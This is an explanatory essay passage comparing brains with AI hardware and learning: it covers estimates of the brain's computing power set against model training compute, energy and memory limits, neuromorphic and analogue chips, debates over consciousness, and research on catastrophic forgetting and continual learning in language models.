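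The system was also slow, taking about 16 seconds to compute each movement, though a rival that predicted pixels took about four minutes. It was sensitive to the camera's position. Someone also had to supply a picture of the goal, which is awkward for an instruction such as "make the room look nicer".

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models that take actions into account. Transformer reports that supporters hope such models will eventually simulate cause and effect outside the physical world too, so that a program could plan a product launch the way a robot plans how to reach for an object. So far, this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

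## Chips compared with neurons, from 1982

V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to choose one movement of a robot arm. A person reaching for a cup chooses a movement in a fraction of a second, using neurons about a million times slower than the switches in a chip. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the contrast between slow neurons and fast behaviour to work out how the brain must be organised. Their argument also explains why raw speed, which Bostrom compared, is a poor guide to how much a brain or a computer can do.

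### The hundred-step limit

A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to the signals it receives. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, the brain has time for only

500 / 5 = 100 steps

between seeing the picture and answering. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, compared this with the best AI programs of the day, which needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

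A conventional computer fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one after another. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, concluded that a brain organised this way would be far too slow, so the brain must do a huge number of things at every step. Neurons also can't send each other long messages. A neuron that fires 100 times a second conveys only about five bits, enough to pick out a letter of the alphabet. Most of the brain's knowledge must therefore lie in the pattern and strength of its connections.

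The brain also has too few neurons to give every possibility its own. Each eye sends the brain about a million fibres, so a separate neuron for every possible line between two points in the image would take a million times a million, or 10^12, neurons, ten times Feldman's figure for the whole brain.

Feldman and colleagues show how a network might work within these limits, using the sentence "Bob threw a ball for charity". Each meaning of each word has its own unit. "Ball" activates a unit for a sphere and, more weakly, one for a dance, while "threw" activates "propel" and "sponsor". Compatible meanings strengthen each other and incompatible ones weaken each other, so at first Bob seems to be propelling a sphere. The words "for charity" then strengthen the dance meaning, which weakens the sphere meaning and leaves "propel" without a suitable object. All the units update at the same time,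 so a larger network need not take more steps.

Thomas and McClelland (2025) explain in *Connectionist Models of Cognition* that this ability of densely connected simple units to solve complex tasks in few steps helped inspire neural networks. Today's language models process each token in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, each with an attention stage and a block of units, so a token passes through 122 stages in sequence. Each stage uses about 300 million weights on average.

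A machine's capacity depends on both its clock speed, which is how many steps it takes a second, and how much it does in each step. A processor that performs one operation per cycle at 2 GHz performs 2 × 10^9 a second. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and if each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, together they handle 10^13 to 10^15 a second. By this count, the brain does at least 5,000 times as much per second as the processor. Chips can also work in parallel, but Feldman and colleagues pointed out that each part of a conventional chip seldom connected to more than six others, while a neuron connects to thousands.

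### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Most estimates of the brain's capacity are in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. In 2009 McClelland assumed that each of 10^15 synapses multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection about 1,000 times a second, which gives 10^18 multiplications a second. The fastest computers of the time were reported to reach 10^15 FLOP/s, so they would have needed a week to simulate ten minutes of thought. He expected computers to reach 10^18 FLOP/s before 2030 if speeds kept doubling every two years, and the American supercomputer Frontier passed that speed in 2022.

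Carlsmith (2020) made a more detailed attempt for the funder Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. The minimum could be lower, because a more efficient design than the brain's might do the same tasks with fewer FLOP/s.

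His main method, which he calls mechanistic, counts signals between cells. It assumes that a process inside a cell matters to what the brain can do only if it changes the signals that the cell sends. Carlsmith starts with the signals arriving at synapses:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second.

He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same range for about 10^11 neurons. He guesses that learning fits within the range too, and that slower chemical signals add little. McClelland's figure is higher mainly because he counted every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a signal was arriving. He knew that only some synapses are active at once, but he had also left out other processes and thought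 the two simplifications might roughly cancel out.

The second method, called functional, estimates the computation needed to do roughly the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. For example, an image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them on this narrow task takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposes that fully human performance would take 100 times more, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He describes his percentages as "very made-up". Similar estimates from the retina vary even more, because Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, while newer networks that predict its actual signals need at least 10,000 times more computation.

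The limit method uses the brain's energy supply, about 20 watts. According to Landauer's principle in physics, erasing one bit of information takes at least

k × T × ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

at body temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. A device running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation erases eight bits, it can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and with the multiplying circuits in current chips only about 10^19. This is not a strict ceiling on what a computer might need to match the brain, since the brain may work without doing anything like arithmetic.

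The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated that the brain sends 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 signals through synapses per second. Supercomputers perform about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each comparable message they can send per second, which implies 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Another rough comparison, by the researcher Paul Christiano, suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either comparison.

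| Method | Estimate for the brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| McClelland, every synapse every millisecond | 10^18 |
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Functional, from the retina | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Limit | probably below 10^19 to 10^21 |
| Communication | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He is a philosopher by training and stressed that neuroscientists do not agree. He also warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. The figure would be higher if single neurons are much more complicated than the usual models assume. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to imitate one detailed model of a neuron. If every neuron took as much computation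 as that network, the brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s.

### A lifetime of computation

A billion seconds is about 32 years, so on Carlsmith's central figure an adult's brain has performed the equivalent of

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in 2025. How these figures compare with the brain depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation.

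| Brain, FLOP/s | 32 years, FLOP | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

The training estimates are also uncertain, but much less so. Epoch AI calculated GPT-4's figure from the hardware and the length of training, and labels it low-precision. When a company discloses too little for that, Epoch AI often infers the figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Grok 4's training run is the largest it knows of, but companies now publish few details. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some later models have probably used more than Grok 4.

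For most of the history of AI, a lack of computing power was a good explanation for why machines had not matched human general intelligence. The IBM 704 of 1954 could do about 12,000 additions a second, so 10^24 FLOP would have taken it 2.6 trillion years. The fastest machine available when McClelland wrote, at 10^15 FLOP/s, would still have needed 32 years. Nobody could therefore have tested whether a network trained with a human lifetime's worth of computation would become generally intelligent. Moravec wrote in the 1990s that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", and these figures strongly support his claim.

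By 2023 a shortage of computing power was a much weaker explanation. If the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, GPT-4's training used twenty lifetimes' worth of computation, yet the model still made mistakes that few adults would make. In that case something else was missing, perhaps a better way to learn. If McClelland's estimate of 10^18 is right, GPT-4 had the equivalent of about seven months and Grok 4 about sixteen years, so a shortage of computing power could still explain part of the gap. At 10^21, it could explain nearly all of the gap. Under Carlsmith's probabilities, a figure that high is unlikely but possible.

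The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth, while a neural network usually starts from random weights. Part of a model's training may therefore replace what a baby inherits. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this inheritance in FLOP.

Running a model takes far less computation than training it. Carlsmith mentions an image network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to process one picture but took about 10^19 to train. A language model needs roughly two FLOP per token for each weight it uses, one to multiply and one to add. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so it needs roughly 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second. That is below Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain. A model may therefore use many human lifetimes' worth of computation in training, but less computation per second than a brain when it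 runs.

The world does not lack chips. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that one site could finish more than 20 such runs in a month. Twenty runs a month would take about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to 160,000 brains at Carlsmith's central figure or 160 at McClelland's.

### Moving data

FLOP/s measure only arithmetic, and Carlsmith warned that something other than arithmetic often limits a computer's performance. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, but conventional computers keep most of their memory apart from the circuits that do the arithmetic, so connection strengths have to be moved between the two. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of the human brain, storing all the connection strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory,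 so his program regenerated the connections at every time step.

Waiting for data from memory can slow a chip greatly. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as Carlsmith's central estimate for a whole brain, but it can read only about 3.4 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. If it runs a model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each, it has to read all 60 billion bytes for every token, so it can produce about 56 tokens a second for one user. Its arithmetic units could handle more than 16,000, so they are idle over 99 per cent of the time.

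The usual remedy is to serve many users together so the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But the model also stores information about every earlier token in each conversation, and this differs from user to user. With long conversations, moving that information becomes the bottleneck instead.

Newer chips have improved most in this respect. Epoch AI compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Their peak arithmetic speed at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold, but their capacity to run AI agents with long contexts grew 4.6-fold, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Memory size, memory speed and links between chips accounted for much of the difference. These capacities are calculated, and one of the newest chips achieved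 about half the predicted rate in a test with a real model.

### Twenty watts

The brain's clearest remaining advantage is that it uses little energy. At 20 watts, a brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules, or 5.6 megawatt-hours, over a billion seconds. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 55,000 times as much. Epoch started from 246 million hours of H100 use at up to 700 watts per chip, then adjusted for other equipment, cooling and chips seldom drawing full power. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague.

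By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed, training Grok 4 took 500 times as many operations as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and each operation used about 110 times as much energy. If the brain performs only 10^13 FLOP/s, the energy per operation is about the same for both, and the whole difference in energy use comes from the number of operations.

The comparison with one person is somewhat unfair, since millions of people can use a model after a single training run. Energy use also does not directly affect ability, since a program gives the same answers on an efficient chip as on a wasteful one. It does affect how much computation a company can afford and how long a robot can run on a battery.

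### Neuromorphic chips

In the 1980s Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, began designing neuromorphic chips, which imitate some of the brain's physical organisation. They usually keep memory next to the circuits that use it. In many designs the artificial neurons send brief pulses only when there is something to signal, so inactive parts use little power. McClelland thought in 2009 that the approach was finally taking off and that truly parallel computing might follow within a decade. Parallel computing did become widespread, but mainly on graphics processors, which are conventional digital chips with thousands of arithmetic units.

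Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic system from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, about a seventy-fifth as many as a human brain, and uses up to 2,600 watts, 130 times as much power as the brain. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on Loihi 2, the type of chip in Hala Point. It produced tokens up to three times as fast as ordinary language models running on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. The results were preliminary, and the model had less than a thousandth as many weights as DeepSeek-V3.

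IBM's NorthPole chip borrows only part of the brain's design, keeping all its memory on the chip but using ordinary digital arithmetic. In 2024 IBM ran a model with 3 billion weights on 16 of these chips and reported that it was 47 times faster than the most energy-efficient graphics processor in its comparison. But each chip holds only about 200 megabytes, so DeepSeek-V3 would need about 1,700 of them even at half a byte per weight. Both systems ran existing kinds of language model faster or more efficiently, but neither gave a model an ability it lacked on ordinary hardware.

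### Hinton on digital and analogue computation

The brain saves energy partly because it is analogue, meaning it computes with continuously varying physical quantities instead of exact numbers. An analogue chip can do the same by representing a signal as a voltage and a weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through a part. The current through the part is then voltage × conductance, so a single part can do a multiplication that takes thousands of transistors on a digital chip. Currents that meet in a wire add up automatically.

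In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 chapter on parallel distributed processing, described the drawback of this saving. No two analogue devices are exactly alike. A network that learns on one device comes to rely on that device's quirks, so its weights would not work properly on another, and what it has learned is lost when the hardware fails. Hinton called this mortal computation. The standard training method is also hard to use on such hardware, because it needs an exact description of what each part did.

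Digital hardware uses more energy, but any suitable chip can run the same weights and get practically the same result. This lets developers use the kind of memory sharing on Bostrom's list during training. They give thousands of copies of a model different pieces of text, average the weight changes each copy computes, and apply the average to every copy.

People can't combine their synapses in this way. A teacher talks, and the student's brain gradually changes until the student can give similar answers. Hinton estimated that a typical sentence contains about a hundred bits of information. One set of changes to a model's trillion weights, at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, as many as 160 billion sentences. The useful content is smaller because many of the changes are redundant. Engineers can often compress them several hundredfold with little loss.

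By 2023 Hinton had come to suspect that digital computation might be the better kind of intelligence wherever energy is cheap. If so, machines would have the advantage in hardware, and their shortfall would have to come from how they learn or what they learn from. Digital copies of a model can share knowledge, but they do so mainly during training. Because the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, a copy that works out something useful in one conversation doesn't pass it on to the others.

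### Whether the material matters

Some philosophers and scientists think that copying the brain's computation on a chip would leave out something essential. Their claims are mostly about consciousness or understanding, which are separate from ability.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. He argued that a computer likewise follows rules about the shapes of symbols without knowing what they mean. In his view, a simulated brain wouldn't understand anything, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. He thought understanding needs the brain's "causal powers", or something equivalent to them.

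Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. They reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. They also think the story seems convincing because the room is easy to picture. If Searle carried out DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic by hand at one operation a second, he would need about 2,300 years for each token, and our intuitions about such a process may be unreliable. Whoever is right, the argument can't explain why machines did worse than people, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect.

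The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive. A computer's program can be separated from the machine that runs it, but Seth argues that brains can't be divided so cleanly, because a neuron's activity is closely tied to keeping the cell alive and because the brain's most basic job is to regulate the body. A functionalist can answer that these processes matter only through their effects on the rest of the system, which another material could in principle reproduce. Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and does not claim that only living things can solve problems.

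*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes consciousness and intelligence as "in principle orthogonal", meaning that a system could have one without the other. Its co-authors include Seth, Legg and Hutter, though not all of them share every view in the report. It also suggests, more speculatively, that many features that theories associate with consciousness are useful for general intelligence. In its illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models are capable of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories one trusts and how one reads the evidence.

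The most specific claim about hardware comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. In this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, acting on one another as a whole, have physical effects beyond those they have separately, whatever program it runs. A conventional computer would have almost no consciousness, even while simulating a brain in full detail, because each transistor directly affects only a few others.

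But the theory also implies that behaviour need not depend on this kind of integration. Over any limited period, a network with feedback loops has an equivalent without loops that gives the same output for every input. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this fact to argue against the theory, because under it only one of the two networks would be conscious even though both behave the same way. The version without loops may need many more parts. In 2014 Larissa Albantakis and colleagues evolved small simulated creatures with a fixed number of parts, and those in more complex environments tended to develop more integrated networks. Integrated hardware may therefore be an efficient way to get an ability, though it isn't the only way.

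A computer's material would limit its ability only if the brain had some feature that affects behaviour and that a digital computer can't imitate. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed such a feature in 1989. He argued that mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed program could prove, so the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. Most logicians reject the argument, partly because it assumes that mathematicians' reasoning is free of contradictions.

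The functionalist reply to such claims is a thought experiment. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a device that sends the same signals at the same times. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves the same way, and the surgeon could go on to replace the rest one at a time. Carlsmith's mechanistic method relies on the same reasoning. The thought experiment doesn't settle whether the person would stay conscious, and Searle thought their experience might fade while their behaviour stayed the same. It also doesn't show how much computing power each device would need. If each one had to run a network as large as the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained, a digital brain would be possible but would need about a million times the computing power of Carlsmith's central estimate.

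## Memory and learning after training, from 1989

Most deployed language models keep nothing from one task to the next unless the software around them saves it, even though a computer can store a book for decades without losing a letter. If an office manager spends an hour teaching a model how the company files its invoices, the model will start the next conversation with the same mistakes. Fellous and colleagues contrast this with a physician, who improves with every patient, and a factory worker, who notices that a machine sounds different and adjusts. A self-driving car that meets an unusual junction learns from it only after the manufacturer gathers data from the whole fleet and installs a new version. GPT-5 scored close to zero for storing long-term memories in *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 proposal for measuring general intelligence.

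An obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it is in use. Researchers call this continual learning if the model retains what it newly learns without losing its old skills. Two psychologists showed in 1989 why this is hard to achieve.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add, in an experiment that French (1999) reviews in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. They started with the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once the network had learned these, McCloskey and Cohen trained it only on the 17 sums that include a two. Within five rounds, its score on the ones fell from 100 to 20 per cent. It was 1 per cent after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth.

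People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but much more gradually than neural networks do. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, compare the two using lists of word pairs. Volunteers learned pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". After mastering the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. A network given the same task lost almost all of the first list before it got a single answer right on the second.

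The cause is that tasks share weights. Suppose a network has two tasks, A and B, and each uses one weight of its own (a or b) and one shared weight (s):

output for A = s + a

output for B = s + b.

All three weights start at 0, and training changes the weights in use by equal amounts until the error is gone. If the correct output for A is 10, training raises s and a to 5 each. The correct output for B is 0, but the network now gives 5, so training on B lowers s and b by 2.5 each. The output for B is now correct, but the shared weight s has dropped to 2.5 and the output for A has fallen to 7.5. Training on B doesn't prevent this because it corrects only the error on B. With nine shared weights instead of one, the output for A would fall from 10 to 1.9.

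Yet one set of weights gets both tasks right: s = 3⅓, a = 6⅔ and b = −3⅓. If training alternates between A and B, the error halves each time the task switches, and the weights settle on those values. The network therefore forgets because of the order of training, even when it has enough capacity for both tasks.

Giving every task its own weights would also prevent forgetting, but shared weights let a network generalize. A network that used entirely separate weights for robins and sparrows could learn nothing about sparrows from robins. Several researchers in the 1990s reduced the overlap between tasks, and French reports that their networks forgot less but generalized less well.

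Brains, too, can sometimes lose old learning when they learn something new. In one experiment, rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second delay no faster the second time, as though the 8-second training had wiped it out. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch quickly between them.

### A fast store and a slow one

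McClelland and colleagues thought the failure of these networks explained a puzzle about human memory. In the 1950s a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and some surrounding tissue from a patient known as H.M. His intelligence and distant memories seemed intact, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events, and he had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation. In other patients the loss extended back 15 years or more. Animal experiments suggest that memories change over time and don't just fade. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience showed no sign of remembering it, while those damaged later remembered much more.

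According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus and neocortex learn at different speeds. The hippocampus records an experience almost at once, using patterns of activity that overlap little, so that one memory does not overwrite another. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes its connections only slightly each time and gradually picks up what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent memories, and the neocortex learns a little from each replay, mixed in with other experience. Recordings from rats support part of this account, showing that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to do so again while it slept.

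A simulation shows why the slow store has to learn slowly. McClelland and colleagues trained a network on facts about plants and animals, such as "a robin can fly" and "an oak has bark", then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. When they repeated only the penguin facts, the network learned them fast but began treating all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that couldn't fly. Mixing the penguin facts with the old ones made learning much slower but hardly disturbed what the network had learned before.

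In *Complementary Learning Systems Theory Updated*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) extended the theory from mammals to machines, writing that intelligent agents "must possess two learning systems". DeepMind, which Hassabis co-founded, had already built game-playing programs that stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them. The brain is evidence that two systems can work, but not that every intelligent agent needs them. A simulation in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* compares a slow-learning "student", a fast-learning "notebook" and the two together. The pair can generalize better than either alone, but copying every noisy memory into the student makes it generalize worse.

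Language models do the slow part of this learning during their main training, which mixes text on all subjects. Afterward, developers have several substitutes for the fast part, but none routinely stores new knowledge in the model's weights.

### Contexts, retrieval and notes

The context window is the nearest thing to a hippocampus, because a model can use a fact after reading it there once. It also has far more room per token than the weights do. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 keeps about 330,000 bytes for each token in its context. Its weights take up 140 billion bytes and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about a hundredth of a byte per token, so they can hold only a highly compressed digest of the training text.

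Storing all that detail takes a lot of memory. A context of a million tokens would take up 330 billion bytes, more than twice as much as the model itself, yet it amounts to about 50 hours of reading, or little more than a new employee's first week. In 2025 the software company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying a row of repeated words. When the window fills up, the harness has to drop or summarize something, and how it does this can greatly affect performance. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

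Retrieval stores information outside the model. The harness turns each document into a vector, finds the vectors closest to that of the current question, and copies the matching documents into the context. This works well for looking things up, but badly when it is unclear from the question which document matters, which is the relevance problem again, or when no single document contains the lesson. A claims handler who has seen 500 cases may sense that a certain kind of invoice is usually fraudulent, while a program that retrieves the five most similar cases may never reveal the pattern.

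A harness can also have the model write notes for its next session. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests two elaborate versions of this, along with six other methods, on Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model with public weights. The first, ACE, keeps a playbook of advice and adds or deletes entries as the model gains experience. The second, GEPA, has a model reflect on its mistakes and rewrite its own instructions, then keeps the rewrites that score best.

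The model went through three unrelated subjects in turn: software tool use, questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA raised its accuracy on finance by almost 40 per cent during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. The model's weights had not changed, so catastrophic forgetting can also happen in written instructions if a program rewrites them to suit the latest task and nothing checks performance on earlier tasks. Keeping separate notes for each task would avoid this, but the harness would have to choose the right notes.

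Notes also leave out whatever is hard to put into words. A person can describe how to ride a bicycle, but a beginner who reads the description will still fall off.

### Fine-tuning one fact at a time

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, does change the weights. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the 1989 one on Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. They taught it twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model counted as having learned this only if it could apply the fact as well as recite it, for example by working out that a Zorvathine container would melt if someone filled it with liquid nitrogen.

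When the researchers taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model answered only 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning the twentieth. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46 per cent. The original model scored 91 per cent with the relevant fact in its prompt, though the marking was more lenient.

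A further experiment separately varied how the model learned a fact and how it learned the next ten. The model retained 44 to 48 per cent when the later facts came with varied examples, and 8 to 9 per cent when they came as repeated statements. How it had learned the original fact made no clear difference. O'Neill and colleagues also forced successive changes to the weights into more separate directions, which should help if the simple account of shared weights is right. Retention on the harder questions was 46.7 per cent with this restriction and 44.4 per cent without it, too small a difference to show a benefit.

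The forgotten facts had not disappeared completely. In 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact after training on repeated statements, yet still gave the original statement a higher probability than before it had learned the fact. The median share of the increase that remained was 69 per cent. The psychologists Hetherington and Seidenberg had likewise found in 1989 that networks often relearned "lost" material very quickly.

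### Changing weights during use

Several recent methods aim to let a model learn from new experience without this damage. In self-distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, is given a worked example in its context. A second copy, the student, is trained to give the same probabilities for each word without the example. This moves what the teacher got from its context into the student's weights. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the teacher was instead the model from the end of the previous stage, so training also pulled the student back towards its earlier behaviour. This version was the only one of the eight methods to finish the three subjects with every score at or above its starting point.

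The same pull was harmful when facts changed. The researchers collected facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and facts that had stayed the same. As the self-distilled model trained on the changes, its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning did better, raising scores on changed facts by 1.6 points on average without a matching loss on the others. But it did badly when the model had to use a company's annual report to predict whether its share price would rise. Chance affects the outcome so much that the reward often reinforced bad reasoning. Self-distillation worked well despite the noise.

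Test-time training adjusts some of a model's weights as it reads, using its errors in predicting the text, so it needs no human labels. The version in this comparison, In-place TTT, reset the weights after every input, so it could not build up skills, and its scores barely changed. The adjusted weights served as a compressed context window. Keeping them would make the learning last but would also bring back the problem of forgetting.

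*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a network called Hope, whose parts update at a whole range of speeds, rather than the two in the brain theory. The paper reports better continual learning and describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to make room for new information. Limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B had ample room for twenty short facts, and the three-weight network above forgot although it had room for both tasks. *CLaaS* (2026) works more like the hippocampus, storing experiences from deployment, including feedback on what the model did, and rehearsing them as it updates the weights.

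Even a working method would be awkward to sell. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, so any change puts them in doubt. Separate weights for each customer would also reduce the efficiency gained by reading each weight once and using it for many users, unless the changes were confined to a small add-on.

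These results come mostly from small models. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* used one model for its main comparison, with reasoning switched off, and larger models may forget less or more. Its results suggest that no single way of updating a model will suit every kind of change, since keeping the model close to its old behaviour protected its skills but damaged its knowledge of facts.

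### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that language models could not replace most office workers mainly because they lacked continual learning. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, then the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play well straight away. Nobody learns the saxophone like this, however good the notes become. Patel thought people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

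Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in an interview with Patel that October. He compared the context window to a person's memory of the day so far. In his view, the brain distils and stores some of that memory during sleep, and language models have no equivalent step.

Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, which holds facts and events that a person can recall and describe, from implicit memory, which holds habits and skills. In *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, Park (2026) argues that language models have only the implicit kind, because they learn gradually, by correcting errors, and spread what they learn over many weights. An explicit store would record an experience after one exposure and recover the whole from a part, as the word "summer" can bring back a beach, the sound of waves and the smell of the breeze. Park thinks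 long-term planning, logical reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know all depend on such a store.

Models now solve very hard mathematics problems, which fits poorly with this claim. Park replies that they have practised implicitly on far more text than anyone could read, and that a correct answer may come from following rules without understanding, as on an abacus. This could explain success on any ordinary test, so Park proposes a stricter one. Developers would train a model without any multiplication problems, then teach it addition and the definition of multiplication. If it could then multiply large numbers, that would be strong evidence of explicit memory. The experiment at Anthropic in which swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer is some evidence against the view that models rely purely on habit, because the model used an intermediate concept that appeared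 nowhere in the text.

Patel's narrower argument does not depend on Park's, because a model could reason explicitly within a conversation and still learn nothing lasting from it. H.M. is a useful comparison because he kept his intelligence but would have had great trouble learning a new job. People with this kind of amnesia can still acquire some skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror. A model with fixed weights can keep far better notes than they can, but it retains no skill from practice once its context is gone.

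Others doubt that lasting learning in the weights is necessary. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Patel in early 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and long contexts could be enough. Much of what a new employee learns is already written down, and a model can read it in minutes. It can share its notes with every other copy, whereas a worker's experience mostly stays with that worker. A developer can also retrain the model every few months on records of its work, mixed with older material. This would do for all the copies roughly what Karpathy thinks sleep does for a person. The developer would need permission to use those records, and a customer's private habits might be too rare in them to affect the model.

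Two quantities in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* could help to settle the disagreement:

backward transfer = average of (final score on an earlier task − score just after learning it)

forward transfer = average of (score on a task just before training on it − the original model's score).

Negative backward transfer means forgetting, while positive forward transfer means that earlier experience helps with something new, as a good employee's usually does. A fair trial would put agents and people into an unfamiliar company for several months and measure both kinds of transfer in each group. Patel would be wrong about the missing ability if agents with fixed weights and good notes kept improving as long as the people did, including at work that is hard to describe. If those agents levelled off once their notes outgrew the context window, and agents with changing weights did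 not, he would be right. Retraining needs a separate test that compares a model retrained on one company's records with the same model given those records in a searchable file.

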